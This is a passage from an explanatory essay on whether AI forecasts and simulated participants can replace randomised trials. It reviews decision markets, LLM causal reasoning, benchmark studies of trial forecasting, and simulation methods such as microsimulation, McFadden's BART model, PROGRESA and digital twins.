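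A very large dataset does not guarantee accurate estimates. Chetty and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook advertising by Brett Gordon and colleagues, who also had an enormous dataset but got badly biased estimates. Facebook had chosen who saw each advertisement using bidding information that the researchers did not have. In *The Experimental Selection Correction Estimator*, Athey, Chetty and Imbens (2025) found that the effect of class size on test scores had the opposite sign when estimated from school records than when measured in a trial in Tennessee. Adjusting for pupils' recorded characteristics did not help, but using the trial to correct the bias did.

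Chetty and colleagues see their method as a complement to trials, because they needed trials to measure its errors. They expect similar accuracy only for similar programmes that serve adults with work histories. Chetty also leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes, so he has an interest in their success.

A more basic limit is that the method can replace a control group but can't estimate a programme's effects before anyone has tried it. The model predicts only what participants would have earned without the training. Their earnings with the training come from the records, after they have taken part.

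### When a correct forecast misleads

A forecaster can be right about what will follow an action and still mislead the person deciding whether to take it. This can happen in a decision market, where people bet on how things will turn out under each option and the organiser cancels the bets on any option not chosen. Supporters of these markets want the prices to guide the choice.

Suppose a council is deciding whether to open the family service, and traders bet on whether a typical family will do well next year. Hard times and good times are equally likely. In hard times, 40% of families will do well with the service and 30% without it. In good times, 80% will do well with it and 70% without it. The council has private figures on the local economy, and there is an 80% chance it will open the service if hard times are coming and a 20% chance if good times are.

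If the service opens, the economy will probably be bad. Traders who understand this will price a good outcome at 48% if the service opens and 62% if it does not, the same figures as in the bottom row of the table. Both prices are correct forecasts, but a council that took the difference between them as the service's effect would reject a service that raises the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points whether the economy is good or bad.

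The prices would measure the effect if traders could learn nothing about the economy from the council's decision. The council could arrange this by publishing its figures before trading starts, or by leaving a few decisions to a coin toss and having the organiser honour only the bets on those decisions. The second option amounts to a small trial.

The error can also make a harmful action look good. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But doctors prescribe it mostly to people with a natural resistance to the disease, who do well on it, and it harms everyone else. If all patients took the drug, only 25% would survive, whereas 40% would survive if none took it. An AI trained on these patients' records could correctly forecast that 74% of people who are about to receive the drug will survive. A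 health service that gave the drug to everyone because of that forecast would cause many deaths.

### Where would an AI's causal assumptions come from?

In most of the examples so far, a person supplied the causal assumptions. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can supply some too. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that LLMs given only the names of two things, such as altitude and temperature, were better than earlier methods at judging which causes the other. *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (2026) notes that this ability depends entirely on the causal mechanism having appeared in the model's training data.

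The causal hierarchy theorem does not rule out learning an action's effects from text, because text can describe interventions as well as observations. Scientific writing often reports what happened when somebody changed something, and *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that LLMs learn these results without doing any experiments. A model that has read thousands of trial reports has second-hand knowledge of interventions.

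Researchers disagree about how much LLMs learn about causes from text. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that training resembles the experimental method because a model sees enough varied texts to work out which circumstances make a difference to what follows. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues instead that LLMs learn correlations between words, and that word order or irrelevant details can change their causal judgements. On either view, a model's assumptions depend heavily on what people have written. If an LLM were trained only on medical writing from before 2002, its training data would include many reports that hormones protect the heart but not the trial result that contradicted them.

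Predicting an action's effects takes accurate statistics as well as correct causal assumptions. Someone who knows that severity is the only confounder still needs to know how many families are in severe difficulty and how each group fares. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a model with the wrong frequencies has no guarantee of reaching correct conclusions about interventions, and it presents evidence that LLMs often do have them wrong. An LLM with access to good records can avoid this problem, but it then has to choose a sound way to analyse them. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave LLMs the background to 744 published policy studies and asked them to design the research. The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, chose the same kind of statistical model as the published study 49.3% of the time. Some of its other choices may have been defensible, and OpenAI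 has released much stronger models since.

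## How well do today's AI systems forecast the results of trials?

LLMs learn about past trials from published research. To test whether they can predict other trials, researchers have given them descriptions of hundreds of real experiments and compared their forecasts with the results. The best recent models do better than simple rules, such as assuming that an intervention has no effect. Their performance is less consistent when they play the part of the participants.

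### Two ways to get a forecast

Suppose the town wants to know how evening tutoring would affect its children's reading. It could describe the planned trial to an LLM and ask for an estimate of the effect. Or it could use simulated participants, which means telling an LLM to answer or act as a described person would. The town would describe several hundred children one at a time, say whether each one receives tutoring, and collect a simulated test result for each. As in a real trial, the estimated effect would be the difference between the average results of the children with and without tutoring.

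Errors can cancel in this subtraction. Suppose tutoring raises the pass rate from 50% to 55%. A simulation that predicts 70% without tutoring and 75% with it is 20 points too high in both groups but gets the effect exactly right. A simulation that predicts 53% for both groups is off by at most 3 points but misses the effect completely. So simulated people can closely resemble real ones even when the simulation is wrong about an intervention's effect.

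Both methods can look better than they are if the model has already read the trial's results. It would then be remembering the answer, which doesn't help with a trial that nobody has run. Researchers usually guard against this by testing a model on results from after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end.

### Survey experiments

In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues compared how well two OpenAI models and 119 human experts forecast the results of one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the experts, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. For the older GPT-3.5, it was 0.07.

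Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues ran a much larger test, published in Nature in 2026. They collected 70 US survey experiments, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. In a survey experiment, people see different messages and then answer the same questions. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate a representative sample of Americans under each condition and compared the simulated answers.

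The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the model's training cutoff, so memorized results are unlikely to explain it. In a second collection of 15 megastudies, each of which tested many interventions at once, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

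GPT-4 was much worse at judging the size of effects. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, who wrote a commentary on the study, notes that the predicted effects were around twice as big as the real ones. A correlation does not reveal this error, even though predicting twice the real effect is exactly as far off as predicting no effect.

Human forecasters also tend to overestimate, so the same remedy of shrinking the forecasts applies. Another response is to rely on a model only to pick the most promising of several interventions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that such rankings are coarser than they look, and that researchers can learn how much coarser only by comparing them with human data. Bickley also reports that combined forecasts from GPT-4 and people were more accurate than forecasts from either alone.

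### What 78% accuracy means for field experiments

Field experiments, which measure behaviour in real settings, are a harder test than surveys because people often say one thing in a survey and do another in daily life. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested models on 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments published in leading economics journals. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, identified the correct conclusion 78% of the time.

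The model had to choose one of three statements. For an experiment on housing vouchers, these were that vouchers reduce employment, that they increase it, and that they have no relationship to it. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Published papers seldom headline a finding of "no relationship", so a guesser who ruled that option out might be right about half the time. The model's 78% is well above both, but it measures only whether the model knew the direction of an effect, because Chen and colleagues removed specific sizes from the conclusions. For example, "job training increases income by 30%" became "job training increases income". A town that knows tutoring raises scores may still not know whether it raises them enough to justify the cost.

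Chen and colleagues asked the model each question 20 times. It was right nearly every time for 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time for 18%. Getting the same answer repeatedly is therefore poor evidence that the answer is correct. The failures were partly related to sensitive subjects such as ethnicity and ethical dilemmas, but subject and tone together explained no more than 8% of the differences in accuracy, too little to identify the bad forecasts in advance.

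To check for memorisation, Chen and colleagues looked separately at papers published in 2024, after GPT-4o's training cutoff of October 2023. Accuracy was higher for these papers than for those from any other year. This is some evidence against memorisation, but economists often circulate drafts long before publication, so the model may have read early versions.

### Can current models forecast the size of an effect?

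Vivalt ran the most informative test so far, asking newer models to predict the sizes of effects and more strictly excluding results that could have been in their training data. Economists often pre-register a trial by publicly recording what they will test, and how, before the results are known. Vivalt selected pre-registered studies whose results first became public in 2026 and dropped any paper with a finding that had appeared earlier in a talk, a news story or a companion paper.

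AI models with no access to the results turned the pre-registrations into forecasting questions. Vivalt then matched the questions to the published findings. Many had no clear match, which left 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Nearly all the studies were randomised, and they included studies of an AI mathematics tutor in Sierra Leone, newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and support for job seekers.

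Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic forecast the effects without access to the internet, and Vivalt scored each one only on results released after its cutoff. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was scored on 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the published result, and its average error was 0.098 SD. Using the average effect from the other papers as the forecast would have put half within 0.082 SD, with an average error of 0.122 SD.

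The average of these errors is about as large as the median effect of an educational programme. To judge whether the forecasts contain real information, we need to compare them with a forecast of no effect.

#### How much of the effects do the forecasts explain?

Vivalt's main measure is the mean squared error, the average of (forecast − result)². Because of the squaring, an error of 0.4 SD counts 16 times as much as an error of 0.1 SD. If the forecast is always zero, this error equals the average squared effect, which shows how much there was to predict.

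| Forecast | All 21 papers | 19 papers, sampling noise removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

Across all 21 papers, the model's squared error was 53% of the squared error from forecasting zero effect (0.0213 versus 0.0400), so it accounted for about 47% of the squared effects.

This understates the model's accuracy because a published result is not exactly the true effect. A trial with a few hundred people can easily come out 0.1 SD too high or too low by chance, and even someone who knew the true effect would then seem to have made a bad forecast. The expected squared error has two parts:

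expected squared error = (forecast − true effect)² + (standard error)²

The second part, sampling noise, doesn't depend on the forecaster. Vivalt had the standard errors for 538 questions from 19 papers and could subtract this noise. On those questions, the average squared error was 0.0236 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.0474 for a forecast of zero, with noise contributing 0.0091 to each. Subtracting it leaves 0.0145 and 0.0383. The model's remaining error is 38% of the zero forecast's, so it accounted for about 62% of the squared effects. Using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast accounted for only about 16%, so most of the model's advantage came from distinguishing between effects rather than from predicting that they tend to be positive.

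Taking square roots turns these figures back into SDs. The typical true effect was about 0.20 SD, and the typical error was about 0.12 SD. Both exceed the averages above because they give extra weight to large values. The forecasts contain a lot of information, but an error of 0.12 SD can still make a useless programme look worthwhile.

#### Do the models know when they are unsure?

Vivalt also asked the models for a range around each forecast that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, which is consistent with good calibration. The oldest model, GPT-5.1, was overconfident: its ranges contained the result 65.3% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a model's stated uncertainty can help a decision-maker see which programmes most need a trial.

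The newer models also largely avoided GPT-4's tendency to predict effects twice their actual size. When GPT-6 Astra's forecast was higher by 1 SD, the actual result was higher by about 0.86 SD on average. That figure would be 0.5 for a model that doubled every effect. The two tests used different methods and experiments, so the improvement may not be due only to better models.

#### How far can the result be trusted?

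GPT-6 Astra's 862 questions are less evidence than they appear to be, because 594 of them came from two papers. One was the Brazilian newspaper study. The other tested admissions at nursing homes and measured such things as racial differences in how the homes responded, so it was not a test of a programme meant to help anyone. Vivalt gave each paper equal weight to stop these two from dominating, but 21 papers is still a small sample.

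Both pre-registrations also contained findings from a pilot, a small early version of the study. The nursing-home plan included the racial differences found in the pilot. When Vivalt excluded all papers with pilot findings, the model's squared error was 0.023, compared with 0.044 for a forecast of zero. This ratio is nearly the same as before, so the pilots do not explain the model's success.

A few papers that the models forecast badly account for much of the total error. GPT-6 Astra's squared error stays between 0.018 and 0.022 when any one paper is omitted, so the result doesn't depend on any single paper. But a town's programme might be one that the models forecast badly, and the average error would then understate how wrong that forecast was.

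If some results had leaked into the training data, we would expect suspiciously accurate forecasts for a few papers. Vivalt removed the most accurately forecast papers one by one, up to nearly half of the 21, and the model still beat the average of the remaining papers. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the whole result, but does not rule it out.

The models clearly beat a forecast of zero, but it is less certain that they beat a careful average of earlier trials of the same programme. In an older collection of 635 evaluations, Vivalt predicted each study's result from the other studies of the same programme, with a median error of 0.093 SD, much larger than GPT-6 Astra's. But the older studies had larger effects, and after an adjustment for this, the difference in squared error could have been due to chance.

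The sample also favours studies that are easy to forecast. Vivalt needed studies with detailed plans and results that matched them, and forecasts tended to be better when the plans were longer. Forecasts based on a town official's two-page proposal for a new service would probably be less accurate. Vivalt argues that forecasts can still be valuable because decision-makers often have no trial to consult, so a forecast only has to be better than their own guesses.

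### When simulated people look right but respond wrongly

Simulated participants appeal to researchers partly because anyone can check whether their answers look realistic, even for an intervention that nobody has tested. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, examined whether this check is useful. They used three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in a real experiment on 11 ways of changing climate beliefs and behaviour.

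On a scale from 0 to 100, the LLMs' simulated answers differed from the real person's answers by about 25 points on average. Standard regressions fitted to human data did only slightly better, at about 23 points. But the LLMs' estimates of the treatment effects were off by around 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions. In countries where the simulated answers were realistic, the simulated effects were not reliably accurate.

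When Li and Ji showed the models answers from similar real people, the simulated answers became more realistic, but the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine cases. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on behaviour rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

The errors were largest for behaviour, and Li and Ji found a likely reason. Among real people, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with action (0.11). Among people simulated by OpenAI's small model, the correlation was 0.39. The simulated people acted on their beliefs much more consistently than real people do, so an intervention that changed their beliefs seemed likely to change their behaviour too.

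#### Training on past experiments

One way to improve simulations is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, SocSci210, of 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 people in 210 American experiments. They fine-tuned models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

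After fine-tuning, the spread of the model's simulated answers was 26% closer to the human spread than the original model's, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. But fine-tuning made predictions of individual answers slightly less accurate. When Kolluri and colleagues instead held back some conditions from experiments the model had partly seen, the improvement was 71%. A fine-tuned model may therefore be most useful when researchers have already tested several versions of an intervention and want to predict the results of another.

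Kolluri and colleagues argue that matching the distribution of answers is the right target because every estimate of a treatment effect depends on it. A perfect match in every group would give the correct effect, but an approximate match might not, as the example of the two pass rates shows. The reported gains are in how closely the distributions match, not in how accurately effects are estimated. The data also come only from the United States.

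### Vaccination trials in Ghana and Sweden

Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, tested how well simulated participants could predict an intervention's effect. They used two completed trials of ways to raise COVID-19 vaccination, both with official records of who was vaccinated. In Sweden, 8,286 adults were offered about $24 to get vaccinated, given one of several other kinds of encouragement, or given nothing extra. In rural Ghana, people in different villages watched short videos that offered about $3 or $10, gave a health message, or did neither.

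Batistoni and colleagues simulated the participants with GPT-4o and four smaller models whose weights are public. They set aside 20% of each trial as a pilot for fine-tuning and compared the forecasts with another 60% that the models never saw. They also fine-tuned the smaller models on other vaccination trials and surveys.

| Estimated effect, in percentage points | Sweden, $24 | Ghana, $3 | Ghana, $10 |
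|---|---|---|---|
| People in the 60% | +4.7 | +13.3 | +11.2 |
| People in the pilot | +2.6 | +22.4 | −6.9 |
| GPT-4o, not tuned | +4.2 | −5.5 | −3.9 |
| Four models tuned on other studies | −5.0 to +45.1 | −13.0 to +13.5 | −14.8 to +11.3 |
| Four models tuned on the pilot | +1.6 to +2.8 | +1.8 to +6.6 | −5.4 to +3.4 |

Without fine-tuning, some models' forecasts of the share of people who would get vaccinated were off by up to 75 percentage points. Training on other studies removed the worst of these errors, but the predicted effects were still erratic. For the same payment in Sweden, one model forecast a rise of 45 percentage points and another forecast a fall of 5.

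However, these models had little chance of learning what cash does. The training collection contained only two cash payments with an observed effect on behaviour, and a labelling mistake made one of them appear to reduce vaccination by 14 points. The models did react to wording. In three of the four, the text of the intervention explained between 61% and 72% of the variation in predictions, but only 0.2% of the variation in what people did.

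Fine-tuning on the pilot made the simulated groups look much more like the real ones. Most of the vaccination rates were now within the range that chance would produce. But the models had largely copied the pilot, including its errors. In Sweden, the pilot's estimate of the payment's effect was too low, and so was the models' estimate. In Ghana, the models mostly learned which of the pilot's villages had high vaccination rates, and this was little use in other villages.

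A simple regression fitted to the same pilot data did just as well. In Sweden, the models could predict to some extent which individuals would get vaccinated, but so could a regression that used only four questions about attitudes to vaccines.

Matching the participants gave no evidence that the tuned models had learned anything about the effects, but the trials were too small to rule it out. In Sweden, the models tuned on the pilot had a typical error of 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 points for a forecast of no effect. Chance variation in the human results could by itself produce an error of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 points in Ghana. The effect of the $10 offer was 11 points in the 60% of the trial used for testing, but about zero when Batistoni and colleagues added another 20%.

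#### Had the models read the results?

The two most impressive forecasts came from models that may have been trained on the published papers. GPT-4o's forecast of 4.2 points for the Swedish payment is closer to the published estimate than to the 4.7 points in the test sample. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B ranked the Ghanaian interventions correctly without fine-tuning. Both models were trained after the trials were published, and nobody outside the companies that built them can inspect their training data.

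The training data of a third model, OLMo 2, are public, so Batistoni and colleagues could search them. They found the Swedish paper but not the Ghanaian one. Yet OLMo 2 did not reproduce the Swedish results. Evidently, a model can be trained on a trial report and still not reproduce its results. A good forecast is therefore suspect if the report was in the training data, but this does not prove that the forecast came from the report.

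### Why do the studies seem to disagree?

One study found accurate forecasts across dozens of trials, but Batistoni and colleagues could not show that models beat a forecast of no effect. The results differ partly because Batistoni and colleagues used weaker models. A model's strength can matter a lot. Lippert and colleagues found that GPT-4 did well on a task that GPT-3.5 failed almost completely. But strength probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since GPT-4 did well in Ashokkumar's survey experiments and Vivalt's models improved only modestly after GPT-5.1. On the results released since May, GPT-5.1 had a squared error of 0.0299, the next four models had between 0.0226 and 0.0235, and GPT-6 Astra had 0.0213.

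The method may matter more, because a model asked directly for an effect can draw on what it has learned from similar trials, such as that reminders usually have little effect and small payments have somewhat more. Vivalt also let the models reason at length before answering. Simulating participants produces one person's answer at a time, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the answers together imply a sensible effect. If the model exaggerates how strongly people respond to a message, simulating thousands of people only repeats the exaggeration.

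Simulations can still predict the direction of an effect. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play the participants in three experiments on foreign-policy decisions. The simulated effects agreed with the human results in all three experiments when participants decided alone, and had the right direction in five of six comparisons when they decided in groups. But the original experiments date from 2022, so the model's training data may have included reports of them. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which interventions to test on people.

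The two studies also measure different things. Vivalt averaged over many trials, which reveals a modest but consistent advantage, while Batistoni and colleagues looked closely at two trials, where chance can hide a real advantage. As a rough conversion, one SD of a yes-or-no outcome such as vaccination is at most 50 percentage points, so GPT-6 Astra's median error of 0.053 SD is at most 2.7 points. A forecast of no effect in the Swedish trial was off by 2.3 points. A model as accurate as Vivalt found might therefore have looked no better than a forecast of zero in Sweden, even though it would clearly beat that forecast over a large set of trials with bigger effects.

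Memorisation is unlikely to explain the difference, because it would have helped the models in the vaccination trials, which were already published, more than the models in Vivalt's test. A better test would have the same current model forecast the same new trials both directly and by simulation. Until someone runs that test, the evidence favours direct forecasts, at least for judging the size of an effect.

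### Long-run effects, new kinds of action and harm

All of these tests score forecasts against what researchers measured, usually an opinion, a choice or a test score, and often within months. Vivalt's sample includes a study of whether talking to an AI reduces loneliness, but one short study of loneliness provides little evidence about how people's lives go over decades. A model that correctly forecast the early results of the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study would have received a perfect score even if it did not predict the harm that emerged decades later.

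The tests also mostly involve familiar kinds of action, such as payments, messages, lessons and help with finding work. Even a trial of a new AI tutor resembles earlier trials of tutoring and educational software. A model can therefore do well by recognising what an intervention has in common with past ones. The results don't show how accurately a model can forecast the effects of an action without close precedents. Its confidence range for such an action might be too narrow, even if its ranges for ordinary trials are about the right width.

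The evidence is weakest on forecasting harm, because Vivalt's sample contained so little of it. If 50 of 1,000 programmes would leave people worse off and the rest would help, a model that always forecast a benefit would be right about the direction 95% of the time but would miss every harmful programme. A more useful model might correctly flag 30 of the 50. But if it also flagged 10% of the good programmes, 95 of its 125 warnings would be false alarms.

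Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Bickley notes that a model could help pick out the most damaging of a set of harmful messages. Spotting a well-meant programme that backfires is probably much harder, because its description suggests it will help. Famous examples such as Scared Straight can't be used to test this, because their results are in current models' training data. Researchers would need a set of new programmes that looked promising but turned out to do harm, with results released after the models' training cutoffs.

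## Can simulated people or a simulated society replace a trial?

A simulation can run the same family through the same year twice, once with a benefit and once without it, which is impossible in real life. The difference between the two outcomes is the benefit's exact effect on that simulated family. Whether the simulation matches how real families would respond depends on what its builders measured and assumed.

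Researchers simulate people and societies in four main ways. They apply new tax and benefit rules to real people's incomes, fit equations to people's past choices, write rules for how individuals interact, or have LLMs play the individuals.

### Applying new rules to real incomes

Finance ministries use tax-and-benefit microsimulation to estimate who would gain or lose from a change in the law. Analysts start with records of real households, including their incomes and children, and write the tax and benefit rules as computer code. The program calculates each household's income under the current and proposed rules. Each household in the records represents a known number of similar households, so the analysts can add up the differences to get a total.

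Suppose a town wants to pay families $200 a month, minus 20 cents for every dollar of monthly income above $2,000.

| Monthly income | Families | Payment to each | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 1,000 | $200 | $200,000 |
| $2,500 | 2,000 | $100 | $200,000 |
| $4,000 | 3,000 | $0 | $0 |

The payments would cost $400,000 a month. The incomes come from records and the payments follow from the rules, so the arithmetic is dependable. But this simple version assumes that every eligible family claims the money and that nobody changes their working hours because of it. If the families on $2,500 cut their hours and earned $2,000 instead, each would receive $200 and the cost would rise to $600,000. The calculation also doesn't show whether the money makes anyone healthier or happier.

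### Fitting equations to past choices

Economists use models of choice to predict how people will respond to a change. In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden tried to forecast how many commuters in the San Francisco area would use BART, a new railway.

McFadden's method gives each way of travelling a score, V, which adds up features such as cost and travel time, with a weight on each. The probability that a person chooses option i is

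P(i) = e^V(i) / (the sum of e^V over all available options)

Researchers measure the time and cost of each person's options and record which one the person chooses, then find the weights on time and cost that best fit those choices. They assume that their equation has the right form and that people will weigh time and money the same way when a new option appears.

*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train, 1977) gives the weights for a model fitted to 771 workers before BART opened. In the model, adding ten minutes of walking to an option roughly halved the odds of choosing it over another, and adding ten minutes on a bus cut those odds by about a quarter.

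The same equation can then predict how many commuters will use a railway that nobody has ridden, because planners know its fares, speed and stations. Suppose driving scores 0 for a group of commuters and the bus scores −1, so 73% drive and 27% take the bus. If a new railway scores −1.5, the equation predicts that 14% will take the train, 63% will drive and 23% will take the bus. The equation also assumes that the railway attracts the same proportion of drivers as of bus passengers, which would be wrong if trains appealed mainly to people who already took the bus.

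### How good was the BART forecast?

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. McFadden's model predicted 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. The table compares the predictions McFadden published in ACCESS Magazine (2002) with those from Train's model. The two sets of actual shares differ slightly because they come from different samples.

| Travel to work | McFadden: predicted | Actual | Train: predicted | Actual |
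|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | 12.3% | 6.8% |

Train's model was of the same type and also used data from before BART, but it predicted nearly twice the actual use of the railway. Most of the error came from overestimating how many commuters would walk to a station. The model predicted 7.5%, but the true figure was 0.6%. Train concluded that walking to BART had some drawback that no earlier way of travelling shared, so the old data could not reveal it. McFadden's total was more accurate, but he admitted in ACCESS Magazine that his team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses.

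### Predicting the effect of a school grant

In 1997 the Mexican government began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families to keep their children in school. To evaluate the programme, the government randomly chose 320 villages to start early and 186 to wait.

In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) tried to predict the trial's result from families in the waiting villages and families in the other villages before payments began. None of these families had received a school grant, but the wages a child gave up by going to school varied.

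Let y be a family's other income, w the wage its child could earn and s the grant. The family has y + s if the child goes to school and y + w if the child works. A second family gets no grant but has other income of y + s and a child who could earn w − s. It also has y + s if the child goes to school and (y + s) + (w − s) = y + w if the child works, so the two families face the same choice.

For example, suppose a family has 500 pesos, a child who could earn 200, and the offer of an 80-peso grant if the child goes to school. The family can have 580 pesos with the child in school or 700 with the child at work. A family with 580 pesos, no grant and a child who could earn 120 has the same two options. A researcher can therefore predict what the first family will do by observing families like the second.

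In Todd and Wolpin's full model, couples decide each year whether to have another child and how each child up to age 15 will spend its time. The model's predictions were close to the effects measured in the trial. Todd and Wolpin then used it to study policies that were not part of the trial, such as doubling the grant, paying a bonus only for finishing junior secondary school, or paying families whether or not their children attended school.

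They did this work after the trial had ended, so it was not strictly a forecast, but they did not use the results for subsidised families to fit the model. The method also assumes that a peso of grant affects a family's decision the same way as a peso of wages. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010) point out in *Education Choices in Mexico* that families may value extra money differently when a child is in school. They fitted their own model to both groups of villages so they could test this assumption. They also found that the programme raised children's wages, because fewer children were looking for work.

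The BART and PROGRESA models both used detailed data on individuals to predict how people would respond to changes in factors they already considered, such as time or lost wages. Those factors varied enough in the existing data to show how much they mattered. The BART models predicted poorly where commuters faced something new.

### Writing rules for a whole society

The models described so far treat each household's decision separately. Agent-based models are for situations where people influence one another, such as an epidemic or a traffic jam. The researcher creates a population of simulated individuals, or agents, and writes rules for how each one responds to the others. The computer applies the rules to every agent, updates the situation and repeats. The researcher may take the agents' ages, homes and contacts from data, but often has to assume the rules.

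Small differences in a simulation's rules can greatly change its result. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example in 1978 that can be adapted to tutoring. Suppose each of 100 children will join a tutoring program once a certain number of others have joined. One child needs nobody else, one needs one other child, one needs two, and so on up to 99. The first child joins, which brings in the second, then the third, until all 100 have joined. But if the child who needed one other child needs two instead, only the first child joins.

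No survey could measure children's willingness accurately enough to tell these two populations apart. The model can still show a researcher that popularity may depend on a few early joiners, but it can't forecast how many children will come. *InterviewSim* (2026) notes that models with hand-written rules often cover only narrow situations and may oversimplify how people decide.

### Replacing the rules with LLMs

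An LLM can replace the written rules. Researchers describe each person and the situation to the model, record the action it outputs, update the simulated world and repeat. The descriptions may come from real surveys. The researchers assume the model's outputs in a new situation will match what those people would do.

An influential early example, *Generative Agents* (2023), describes a simulated town called Smallville, whose LLM inhabitants made plans, remembered events and talked to one another. The researchers tested whether the agents were believable by asking 100 people to compare their interview answers with those from simpler versions of the agents and from a human author. They did not test whether a real town would behave the same way.

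The extra realism also makes a simulation's results harder to explain. *Too human to model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2026) considers when LLM agents become too detailed and intractable for modelling, which usually depends on simplification. In Granovetter's example, anyone can find the child whose rule stopped the others from joining, but finding the cause is much harder when thousands of agents have held long conversations.

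LLM agents can also get social influence wrong. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* compared simulated and real people's susceptibility to misinformation. The simulated people's sharing followed their beliefs too closely and varied little with the characteristics of their personal networks. This is a serious fault when simulating a programme meant to spread from friend to friend.

### Digital twins of real people

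A digital twin, in this research, is an LLM that uses detailed information about a real person to try to answer as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also completed surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the test questions again, which showed how consistent their own answers were. The researchers have since revised the study using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

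| Method | Match with people's answers to the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Twin given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best twins' accuracy was about two-thirds of the way from that of guessing the most common answer to that of people's own consistency. They were much worse at predicting choices in economic games, in which people decided whether to share money or trust a stranger with it. In these games, the twins tended to choose whatever earned the most, and using them was about as accurate as predicting the average choice for everyone.

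The twins also exaggerated the effects in the experiments, typically by a factor of 4.9. Twins given only demographic information exaggerated them by a factor of 8.2. The simulated and real effects correlated at 0.92, but five experiments are too few to show how well the twins would rank other interventions.

#### The funhouse mirrors study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test with less familiar questions. They created a digital twin of each participant by giving OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the participants and their twins. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share misinformation and attitudes to hiring algorithms.

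Peng and colleagues scored each answer by how close it was to the person's own. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 would score 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for personas that had only demographic facts, 0.734 for an LLM that knew nothing about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The detailed information helped more in predicting who would score higher than whom, but the correlation was still only about 0.20.

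Peng and colleagues identified five distortions:

- Insufficient individuation: the twins were too alike, and their answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- Stereotyping: a twin's answers were closer to those of a persona with the same demographics than to those of the actual person.
- Representation bias: twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
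- Ideological bias: twins were more trusting of other people and more favourable to technology.
- Hyper-rationality: twins knew more than their human counterparts and made fewer mistakes in reasoning.

The last distortion can directly affect a forecast of an intervention. People often stay with the option they get by doing nothing, and governments use this tendency when they enrol workers in pensions automatically. The twins did not show this tendency in a new experiment but showed it strongly in a famous one, probably because the model's training data included the famous result.

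The study appeared in the journal Science Advances, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. In September, Gupta (2026) reported the finding for Science News in *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*.

#### Will better twins solve the problem?

Park and colleagues' best twins were closer to the real person than to an LLM with no personal information, so twins do not always lack individuality. The study's interviews and surveys covered subjects close to the test questions, which is probably one reason for the better result. The interview contained the answers to about 10% of the test questions, and a reader might infer the answers to another 40% from it.

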